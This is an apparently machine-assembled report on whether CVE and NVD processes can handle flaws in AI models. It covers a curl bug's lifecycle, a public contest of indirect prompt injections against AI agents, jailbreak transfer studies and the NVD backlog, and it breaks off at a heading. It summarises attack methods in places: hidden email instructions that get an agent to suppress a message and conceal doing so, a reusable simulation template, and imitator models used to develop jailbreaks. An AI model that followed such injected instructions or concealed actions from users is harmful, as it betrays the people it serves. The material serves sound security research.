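# Can public vulnerability databases and coordinators handle flaws in AI models?

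## How software flaws are reported, numbered and scored, and how flaws in AI models differ

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use to read, change or block something they should not be able to. Suppliers, researchers and governments deal with these weaknesses through shared public systems. The central one is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which began in 1999. It assigns individual numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that researchers and administrators in different countries can be sure they mean the same bug. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and other details to the numbered entries. National coordinators, which are public or publicly funded teams, bring suppliers together when a bug affects several of them.

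Public vulnerability databases and coordinators developed to handle flaws in ordinary software, which people release in numbered versions and repair with patches. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from code that a programmer writes line by line. A flawed model may give dangerous instructions that its developer trained it to refuse, or obey orders that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Whether the existing institutions can handle such flaws depends a good deal on how they deal with ordinary bugs.

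### A bug in curl, from report to scanner

curl is a free program for moving data to and from internet addresses, and many other applications contain its code. Stenberg (2026), in *bearer token leak on cross-protocol redirect*, announced a bug in how it handles bearer tokens, strings of characters that give access to whoever holds them. If curl sent a token to a website, and the site replied with a redirect to a mail or directory server, curl could pass the token on to that second server. The user must first have switched on redirects to such servers, and the new address must include a user name. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called this "a highly unusual combination".

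Someone using the name anonymous237 reported the bug on 9 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that passes bug reports to software makers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, describes how curl handles such reports. At first, only the reporter and the curl security team, made up of seven experienced maintainers at the time, can see the report. The team quickly dismisses most reports because they don't identify a real security problem. If a report looks sound, the team runs the reporter's code and asks questions. The team and the reporter then agree on a severity and work out a first patch, partly to check that they have understood the fault. No government body takes part in this step or funds it. The maintainers do the work, and an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, pays rewards to reporters. curl's *bearer token leak on cross-protocol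 redirect* (2026), the project's own data file, lists a $505 award for this bug.

curl then reserved the identifier CVE-2025-14524 on 11 December, two days after the report, according to the copy of the record in GCVE's *GHSA-G897-JVJX-78VG* (2026). curl is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation permitted to assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, in this case its own software. CNAs take part voluntarily. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, is the CVE programme's secretariat, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it, as MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* states. A supplier that is not a CNA can ask MITRE for an identifier. If the supplier refuses to ask, or nobody can reach it, MITRE accepts a request from the person who found the bug.

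curl then warned the people who would have to act. On 30 December its team wrote to a mailing list for makers of open-source operating systems, who ship curl inside their own products and needed time to prepare updates. The repaired version, curl 8.18.0, and the public advisory came out together on 7 January 2026. This is coordinated disclosure: telling the affected suppliers first, and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The CVE Program does not impose a disclosure policy on its CNAs, but governments encourage the practice. In July 2026 CISA and the US National Security Agency, with partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands, issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes, which Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, reported.

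curl published the CVE record on 8 January, and the NVD had a copy eight minutes later. The NVD plays no part in disclosure or in publishing CVE records, as its operator explains in NIST's *CVE FAQs*. NIST is the US government's standards agency, and the NVD's job is what it calls enrichment. In NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst reads the references in the record, searches the web for anything else that is public, and fills in three standard fields, which a colleague then checks.

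The first field is the weakness type, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue. The curl project had already chosen CWE-522, insufficiently protected credentials. The change history in OpenCVE's *bearer token leak on cross-protocol redirect* (2026) shows that the NVD added CWE-601, redirection to an untrusted site, on 20 January. Both are defensible because the flaw leaked a credential through a redirect.

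The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on the scorer's answers to a fixed set of questions. The attack on this bug works over a network and needs no account, but it is difficult and requires a user to do something. If it succeeds, it exposes confidential data but does not alter or block anything. A formula turns these answers into an exploitability score of 1.6 and an impact score of 3.6, both shown in the security company Intruder's CVE monitor. Before rounding, the two add up to about 5.22, and the formula always rounds up, so the bug scores 5.3, or "medium", whereas curl itself rated it "low". CISA supplied the 5.3 score on 9 January through a separate programme that adds data to CVE records. The NVD generally scores a bug only if nobody else has.

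The third field names the affected product using Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme that machines can match. The NVD's entry covers curl from version 7.33.0 up to, but not including, 8.18.0. Public money pays for all this work, but there is not enough of it, and NIST could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It now aims to enrich only bugs that attackers are known to be using, bugs in software the federal government uses, and bugs in a class of critical software.

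Most companies encounter the bug at the last step, when a scanner checks their machines. Tenable, which sells a scanner called Nessus, released a check for the bug on 19 January, a day before the NVD added the product name. The check does not try the attack. Tenable's *Curl 7.33.0 < 8.18.0 OAuth2 Bearer Token Leak (CVE-2025-14524)* (2026) warns that Nessus relies only on the version number the program reports. Customers pay for the scanner, and their own staff install the update.

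That shortcut takes little effort and is usually good enough, but it can mislead. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026) records that the operating system's 24.04 release kept curl 8.5.0 and added the fix to it. A scanner that checked only the version number would raise a false alarm.

### What counts as a vulnerability, and what the process assumes

CNAs work from a two-part definition of a vulnerability in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The first part describes a case of "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second part is looser and describes a "set of conditions or behaviors" that lets somebody break an explicit or implied security policy.

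People who work on AI tend to use the broader term "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about reporting forms for AI systems, defines a flaw in almost the same terms as that second half, except that the broken policy may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. The paper defines an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It defines a vulnerability in the same words as a hazard, and the difference is mostly that safety engineers say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability". The curl bug was a flaw and a vulnerability from the day version 7.33.0 came out. It would have led to an incident if somebody had used it to steal a token, but curl's security team knew of no such attack when curl published the advisory.

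The process makes four assumptions about a bug, and the CVE rules hold to some of them more tightly than others.

The strictest requirement is that every CVE record identify at least one product that is affected or might be. The next concerns affected versions, which a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can identify by date as well as by version number. The rules also include a special tag for products that exist only as online services. But scanners such as Nessus need a version number to compare, and customers of an online service have no version number to check and nothing to install.

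People who report software flaws are expected to provide a repeatable demonstration, though more by custom than by rule. The CVE Program asks CNAs only for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists. The curl team, for example, wants code that it can run, and it also uses that code to separate the few real reports from the many mistaken ones.

The last assumption is that a flaw can be fixed. A CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix is available, but the counting rules still depend on the idea of a fix. Two faults get two numbers if the supplier could fix each one without the other, and a CNA that is unsure whether this holds should assign a single number. Counting vulnerabilities by the number of possible separate repairs makes sense for a program made of lines of code.

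### Three kinds of AI-related flaw

Talk of "AI vulnerabilities" runs together three things that need different handling.

An AI-found software vulnerability is an ordinary bug that an AI system discovered. If an AI system had found the token leak by reading curl's source code, the advisory, the patch and the scanner check could all have been the same. The description in the CVE record would also have been the same, because the rules don't allow descriptions to credit people, organisations or tools. Credits go in a separate, optional field.

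An AI-product vulnerability is a security flaw in an application, framework or service that uses a model. For example, a chatbot website might show one customer's saved conversations to another because the server doesn't check which customer is making the request. The flaw is in the server's code, not the model. The supplier can fix it by adding the missing check, so the CVE process fits quite well. Under the rules, CNAs may not decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, so they cannot refuse one merely because the flaw involves AI.

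A model-behaviour flaw is in what the trained model does, rather than in a faulty line of code. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison, then explain it when the user asks for the recipe as a scene in a play. The second request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. People disagree about whether such a flaw should get a CVE identifier, partly because the rules tell CNAs, the organisations that assign these identifiers, that in most cases a way round "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques does not count as a vulnerability.

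It can be unclear whether a flaw lies in the model or in the product built around it. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them. If an email assistant then sends private files to a stranger, the flaw could be that the model followed the instructions or that the product gave it access to the files.

Bugs found by AI raise no new question of definition, but they take up capacity that the other two kinds would need. Somebody must confirm, number and describe each real bug and reject each false report. CISA published a plan for better CVE data in September 2026, and *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026) linked the coming changes to the growth of automated and AI-enabled tools across software development. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that the number of CVEs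 was surging and that outside experts were sceptical of the plan, partly because it did not address the problem of software identifiers. That problem matters for AI as well, since models are even harder to name than programs.

The rules already allow for a shortage of staff. MITRE is one of the "CNAs of last resort", which assign numbers when no better-placed CNA will. The rules let these CNAs save effort by not notifying suppliers who are not CNAs and by not publishing advisories. Reports about model behaviour would add to the work of some of the same people, and each would probably take longer to handle because so little about them is standard.

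### Frequency, transfer and poor reproducibility

Three properties of model-behaviour flaws put pressure on the assumptions behind the process.

The easiest difference to see is how frequently flaws turn up in AI models. If a prompt framed as a scene in a play stops working, an attacker can reframe it as a letter from a grandmother or translate it into another language, and can have a second AI system write the variations. A thousand working prompts might be a thousand flaws or one. The CVE test, which is whether flaws can be fixed separately, gives no clear answer, because retraining a model changes its response to many prompts at once and the developer cannot say in advance which. Under the CVE rules, a CNA in doubt should assign one number. That would limit the number of entries, but a single entry for "this model can be talked out of its refusals" would be of little use.

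An attack transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another. Transfer strains the assumption that a flaw belongs to a named product. Ordinary bugs also spread between products, but people can trace how. OSV's *CVE-2025-14524* (2026) links the curl bug to security notices from sixteen downstream sources under one number, because they all deal with the same code. The rules require products that share the vulnerable code to share the identifier. If products do not share the code, or the CNA is unsure whether they do, each product should get its own identifier.

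A jailbreak that works on chatbots from five companies would get five CVE numbers, if it qualified for any, because the companies trained their models separately. The only link between the numbers would be whatever the CNAs wrote in the descriptions. No one can look up which other models are affected, the way they can look up which products contain curl, so someone has to try the attack on each model. Longpre and colleagues add that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so the person who found the flaw has to report it to every company separately.

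Even a single model can be hard to identify precisely. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families and versions, with different modes. People use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need all of these details, and the user's location, to repair a flaw. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

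Flaws in AI models can be hard to reproduce, while vulnerability reporting assumes that a flaw can be demonstrated repeatedly. A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so a prompt that triggers a flaw once may not trigger it the next time. The company may also have changed the model between attempts. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, often related to timing, but a programmer can usually trace them to a place in the code and see why they come and go.

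The same uncertainty makes it hard to confirm that a model has been fixed. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in ten. If a tester tries it ten times after a supposed fix and gets ten refusals, that is weak evidence that the fix worked, because an unfixed model would also refuse all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 refusals in a row to bring that probability below 5%. A useful report would therefore have to give the number of attempts, the number of successes and the settings, none of which is required in a CVE record.

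### Naming, describing, coordinating and fixing

Handling the curl bug involved four kinds of work that are easy to mistake for one. Naming gave the bug a number that everybody could use. Describing added the weakness type, the severity and the list of affected versions. Coordinating meant the operating-system makers heard about it in time. Fixing happened first in curl's source code and then, separately, on every machine where somebody installed the update.

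An institution can do one of these well and another badly or not at all. NIST points out that MITRE does not help anyone patch the bugs on the CVE list. A bug outside the NVD's present priorities may have a number but no enrichment. The curl bug had a name from its third day, but curl, CISA and the NVD never fully agreed on how to describe it. Users of Ubuntu 25.04 got no fix because support for that release had ended.

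With flaws in model behaviour, the four can occur separately in other ways. A registry could give a jailbreak a number on the day it appears, even if nobody knows how to repair the models it works on. Or a developer might retrain its chatbot until the prompt stops working, without telling anyone. That would fix the flaw in one product, but the flaw would still have no name, and a rival whose model is vulnerable to the same prompt would not learn about it.

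## A public competition that produced 8,648 successful attacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email, running commands or clicking through web pages. Gray Swan AI, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, offered $40,000 in prizes to members of the public who could hijack such agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that in three weeks 464 people attacked 13 models and made 271,588 attempts, 8,648 of which succeeded. No model resisted every attack. Nobody filed the successful attacks as flaw reports, but they give a good idea of what a registry would have to handle if somebody did.

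### The task and what counted as success

Participants wrote indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in content such as an email or web page rather than typed into the chat. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox and tries to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 had it work on code, and 8 had it operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

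Most attacks had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second AI model scored whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. If the agent took the harmful action and then mentioned it, the attack counted as a failure.

A registry that did not require concealment would count roughly twice as many successful attacks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and four times as many against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those cases also passed the concealment test, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. Opus had the lowest published rate, 0.5%, and only 24% of its harmful actions passed the concealment test.

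Attacks were easier than usual because participants could read the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to aim for, and because Gray Swan had asked providers to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance. Anthropic, whose models performed best, proposed the contest and advised on its design, though participants did not know which model they were attacking. The rates describe models available in 2025, which are now an earlier generation.

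An earlier agent contest on the same platform, in March and April 2025, was larger. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. They replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One attack per target behaviour produced 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten attacks per behaviour produced nearly all of them on most models.

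The two contests had similar success rates per attempt, about 3.4% and 3.2%. But the 2025 contest did not require concealment, and it also allowed attacks typed straight into the chat. The direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, against 27.1% for indirect ones. Someone could therefore report an eightfold improvement by comparing 27.1% with 3.2%, or almost none by comparing the overall rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often fail in this way because the studies measure different things under the same name.

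### How far the attacks carried over

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Only 44 of these attacks had originally worked on Opus, and those 44 worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. By contrast, of the attacks that had originally worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

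Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the best-defended models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only strong prompts beat Opus, and strong prompts work on more models. The contest results can't distinguish between these explanations. Forty-four is also a small sample, and participants could see a prompt work on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

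Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what predicts whether an attack that works on one model will work on another, using jailbreaks rather than hidden instructions. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, and defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness score of those answers. They measured how similar two models are internally by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the same prompts were close together in both models' internal representations. A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction was better when the two models were more similar.

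Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones. A registry could therefore use similarity to decide which models to test first, but not which ones to skip. For closed models, only the developer could measure similarity.

An attacker can also train a model to resemble the target. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the original. An attacker could develop a jailbreak this way without sending the target any suspicious requests.

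Other evidence on whether attacks transfer between models is mixed. Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. But in *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published jailbreaks on ten models, and one jailbreak worked every time on one model, 94% of the time on another and never on a third.

Attacks transfer so unevenly between models that they have to be tested on each one. Dziemian and colleagues needed about 39,000 runs to test their 2,679 attacks on 15 models, even though they tried each attack only once per model.

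Gray Swan gave each participating company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. OpenAI would therefore not automatically have seen the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus, although at least 44% of them also worked on OpenAI's models.

### How many flaws is that?

One participant found a template that presents the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a control panel, and reused it with small changes. It produced 63 successful attacks, in 21 scenarios, on nine models. A registry would record 63 flaws if it counted prompts, 21 if it counted target behaviours, nine if it counted affected models and one if it counted the template. The CVE rules, if they covered such attacks, would probably give nine, because products that do not share code get separate CVE numbers.

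The counting rule changes the totals for the whole contest just as much. The table's last column assumes, purely for illustration, that an analyst spends one hour on each entry and works 40 hours a week.

| What counts as one flaw | Entries | One analyst's time |
|---|---|---|
| A successful prompt | 8,648 | 216 weeks |
| A combination of model and target behaviour | about 380 | 9 to 10 weeks |
| A target behaviour | 41 (37 without a pilot round) | about a week |
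| An attack strategy | 27 | under a week |
| An affected model | 13 | under two days |

The figure of 380 is an estimate: the 2,679 replayed attacks divided by their average of about seven per combination.

Counting attacks by prompt mostly measures how much effort the attackers put in. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates on the same model and scenario, so two prompts that differ by a comma count as separate attacks. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. A contest twice as long would probably have produced about twice as many entries.

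The organisers wrote 41 scenarios and picked 13 models, and attackers succeeded in every scenario and against every model. Counting flaws by behaviour or by model would therefore give 41 or 13, numbers the organisers chose.

Strategies look more promising because they describe how an attack works, but settling on 27 of them was also a choice. Dziemian and colleagues had an AI model label the submissions, grouped more than 150,000 labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then reduced those to 27 using another model and some manual checking. The average attempt used four strategies, so the categories overlap heavily. They are also a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, because the success rate for 24 of the 27 is between 3.0% and 4.3%.

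Giving each combination of model and behaviour its own entry would probably serve developers best, because each entry would have one owner and an outcome that a program can usually check. But the same trick may appear in dozens of entries. Grouping near-identical prompts would solve this for the simulation template. However, Dziemian and colleagues found only five templates that worked in at least three scenarios, which together accounted for 117 attacks, so most of the successful attacks would need another rule.

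None of these totals predicts how many reports a registry would get in an ordinary month. The contest paid people to attack, and the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity. Without prizes, fewer people would look for flaws, and many of those who found one by accident would probably not report it. But one person with an automated attack tool might submit thousands of working prompts.

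### Why the same attack may not work twice

Someone will want to reproduce a flaw before a registry lists it, and that was hard even for the competition's organisers. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

If a prompt works with probability p on each independent try, a tester needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1−p) tries for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. That means 5 tries at p = 0.5, 29 at p = 0.1 (the earlier example of a jailbreak that works one time in ten), and 149 at p = 0.02.

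The contest's success rates can't be used as values of p. The 0.5% for Opus is an average over thousands of different prompts, most of which may never work, while the few that do may succeed half the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different levels of randomness, the average success rate hardly changed over most of the range, but the success rates of individual prompts changed a lot.

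More attempts also give the judging software more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 149 attempts on a model without the flaw have a 78% chance of producing at least one false success.

Lowering a model's randomness makes results easier to reproduce, but some variation remains. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had different outcomes in different runs. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. On the model Larsen examined most closely, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least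 stable, so results may be hardest to reproduce where the line between allowed and forbidden is vague.

The model may also have changed between the report and the test. Users of ordinary software generally choose when to adopt a new version, but a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) treats this difference as a risk in the software supply chain. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten releases in nineteen months. All nine providers they examined offer dated or versioned names, which a flaw report could cite. But none lets an outsider check that the model answering is the one the provider evaluated, and none of the seven with a consumer chatbot discloses which dated version it uses.

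Outsiders can at least detect some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Two of them, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, so a registry could afford to run such checks itself. The checks would show that a model had changed, but not how. Replicate, a hosting company, offers a better solution by labeling each version with a code computed from its contents. A tester can use the code to confirm that the model is still the same, as Abraham and Bucknall note.

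To reproduce an attack on an agent, a tester must also recreate the conditions in which it happened. Each injection in the contest was placed at a specific point in a prepared conversation, with particular tools available, and in some scenarios another AI model generated the tools' replies. Gray Swan could rerun the attacks because it had built the scenarios and kept them. A person whose email assistant misbehaves has often seen only its final reply, which isn't enough to recreate those conditions.

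### Rebuilding published jailbreaks

Published jailbreaks should be easier to reproduce because their methods are already written down. Fang and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read a paper and write code to carry out its attack, taking 28 minutes on average. Across 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions' success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates.

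That average makes the system look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high, and were off by 5.7 points on average. Attacks that fell far short also got an extra round of repairs, while those that overshot did not.

For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions rebuilt from the paper alone with versions rebuilt from the paper and the original code. Access to the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. A CVE record describes a flaw in words, which for some jailbreaks would leave out details that determine whether the attack works.

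Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published success rates at all. The reasons they give include different definitions of success and newer models. The AI testing consortium MLCommons released their benchmark in October 2026. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then altered by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, although three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers. They had planned to test ten models, but two dropped out when the hosting company changed its catalogue.

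The judging was a weak point. Compared with human labels, the automatic judges passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Those error rates cannot have held in the main run, because the judges would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, and the benchmark's reported rate was about half that. The error in the headline figures is therefore unknown, and part of the rise could come from judges misclassifying oddly formatted answers. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

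MLCommons withholds the attack prompts, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. A public registry would also have to choose whether to publish prompts, and if it left them out, most readers could not check its entries.

### What "fixed" can mean

The curl flaw was fixed in version 8.18.0 and later. A model developer can truthfully say that a prompt has stopped working in tests, but it may still work occasionally. If 149 tries in a row fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the prompt's success rate is below 2%. But if the rate is 1%, an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 assistants will still succeed about 100 times.

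Testing a model on the old prompts also reveals little about how it would handle new ones. In the transfer experiment, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two extra models, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is an improvement, but about 430 attacks still worked on a model that nobody in the contest had targeted. Attacks written for it would presumably succeed more often. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% and bypassed them easily.

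A developer's fix can also make a model refuse too much. Three models did better under attack in the MLCommons benchmark, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was this over-refusal, real robustness, or a failure to understand the disguised requests.

Companies that build products around a model can limit the harm from attacks without changing the model. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides which actions to take. If an email assistant cannot send files without the user's approval, a hidden instruction to send them does much less harm. A registry could mark that product as fixed, but it would have to leave the model's entry open because other products built on the same model may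 lack that safeguard.

Even withdrawing a model may not remove it everywhere. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

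## The backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database

A registry of flaws in AI models would need people to check and describe its entries. NIST already pays people to do this for ordinary software, and they have had a backlog since early 2024.

### How the backlog formed

Contractors do almost all of the NVD's enrichment. In February 2024 their contract lapsed and the work nearly stopped, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST could give the contract only to a small business, and a larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, so it needed a replacement. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, but they did not sign a new contract until May 2024 or have a fully trained team until November.

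The NVD also ran short of money at the same time. CISA had given it nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of its funding, and gave nothing the following year. The inspector general blames a NIST division chief who was unwilling to ask for more. NIST's lawyers reply that the division did ask, and that it received one-off sums of about $2.3 million and $2 million over the next two years, a little over half of what it had lost each year. They also point to the spread of AI and the growth in reported bugs. Those trends may explain why the backlog kept growing, but not why processing stopped in the month the contract ended.

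NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, so it needed to process about 6,200 a month, roughly half from the backlog and half new. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties would have processed about 5,300 a month. NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month through the end of 2025, and by then more than 27,000 records were waiting.

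Some of the delay was avoidable. CISA began publishing its own enrichment data in May 2024, but NIST was unwilling to use it until March 2025, when it changed its system to show which agency had supplied each field. The two agencies repeated each other's work at least 21,000 times. But the inspector general put the cost of this duplication at only about $200,000 over a year and a half, so ending it would not have cleared the backlog.

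NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026), which implies a previous record of about 29,000. Output had been much lower in 2024, so part of the increase was a recovery from the contract lapse. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) reports a 130% rise from 2024 to 2025, which implies that NIST enriched roughly 18,000 records in 2024.

CVE Numbering Authorities published 48,171 CVE records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so NIST fell about 6,000 further behind even in its best year. It fell behind by roughly as many again in the next three and a half months. On 14 April 2026, about 33,500 records were awaiting or undergoing analysis, according to dashboard figures in jericho.blog's *NVD Gives Up* (2026). NIST says submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly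 a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

### What NIST decided on 15 April 2026

NIST no longer tries to enrich every CVE record. It still adds them all to the NVD, but gives priority to three groups. The first is bugs that attackers are known to have used, as listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day. The second is bugs in software that the federal government uses. The third is bugs in "critical software", which a 2021 executive order defines by what the software can do, such as run with elevated privileges or control access to data.

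NIST labels everything else "Not Scheduled". It also gave this label to all backlogged records that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026. The queue awaiting enrichment fell from 32,495 records on 14 April to 3,255 the next day, almost entirely because of this relabelling. NIST says it may return to the older records as resources allow, using the same priorities.

NIST also dropped its policy of scoring the severity of every bug, including those the supplier had already scored. It now scores a bug only if nobody else has, if the existing score looks clearly wrong, or if a user asks. It no longer re-examines every record that somebody edits after enrichment, only those it knows have changed in a way that matters.

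Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a record, score a bug or look again at an edited entry. NIST reviews enrichment requests and schedules them as resources allow, with no set deadline. This helps people who already know that a particular bug matters, but it is much less useful to administrators who rely on the NVD to find out which bugs matter.

The new status counts are easy to misread. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (2026), a jericho.blog post by a blogger who has followed the NVD for years, reports 123,755 "Not Scheduled" records on 15 April and only 46,788 on 7 May. Most of the fall came in steps of almost 20,000, and the post asks where the records went. NIST probably moved most of them to "Modified After Enrichment", a category the post left out of its comparison. NIST had announced that it would move the records it deferred in 2025 to that category,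 in batches over two weeks. About 94,500 records carried the old "Deferred" label just before the change, so four batches of roughly 20,000 would fit, though the last came about a week late. If this is right, NIST did not enrich 77,000 records in three weeks, and most of the 123,755 had been through enrichment once before.

### Arrivals against capacity

The number of new records jumped soon after the policy took effect. Disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat researchers (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In a document published in September, CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVEs and cited a projection of 96,000 for the whole year. The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If CISA's count ran to the end of August, CNAs published about 12,500 a month after that.

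Most forecasters had expected far fewer. In February the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast about 50,000 for the year, although CSO (2026) reported that FIRST had also modelled realistic scenarios above 100,000. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135.

The table compares the arrivals with NIST's average output in 2025, about 3,500 records a month.

| Period | New records a month | Share NIST could enrich at its 2025 pace |
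|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | about 4,000 | 87% |
| January 2026 | 5,045 | 69% |
| August 2026 | 10,740 | 33% |
| August 2026, priority groups only | about 6,700 | 53% |

The last row is an estimate based on the first two months of the new policy. Bos counted 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June, and found that NIST had selected 8,342 of them, or 62%, for enrichment. If NIST selected the same share in August, it would have received almost twice as many records in its priority groups alone as it could handle at its 2025 pace. The new policy would then have slowed the growth of the backlog without stopping it.

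There were early signs of this. By the end of the two months NIST had analysed 6,759 of the 8,342 records, leaving 1,583. The analysed records amount to about 3,400 a month, close to NIST's 2025 average, although it may also have worked on older records that this count leaves out. The median wait for analysis fell from more than ten days in January to less than two in June, but the median includes only finished records, so it understates the wait while slower ones are still pending. Bos's employer sells a replacement for the missing enrichment, which gives it a reason to stress the gaps.

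Hiring more analysts could close the gap. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) puts the NVD's staff at 21 analysts, which means each enriched an average of about 2,000 records in 2025, or roughly one per hour of full-time work. At that rate, NIST would need about 64 analysts to enrich every record that arrived in a month like August. The NVD's budget was roughly $7.6 million in 2023, so tripling it would bring it to about $23 million a year. These estimates are consistent with the article's request to Congress for tens of millions of dollars a year and several times as many analysts.

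### If the model attacks had been CVE records

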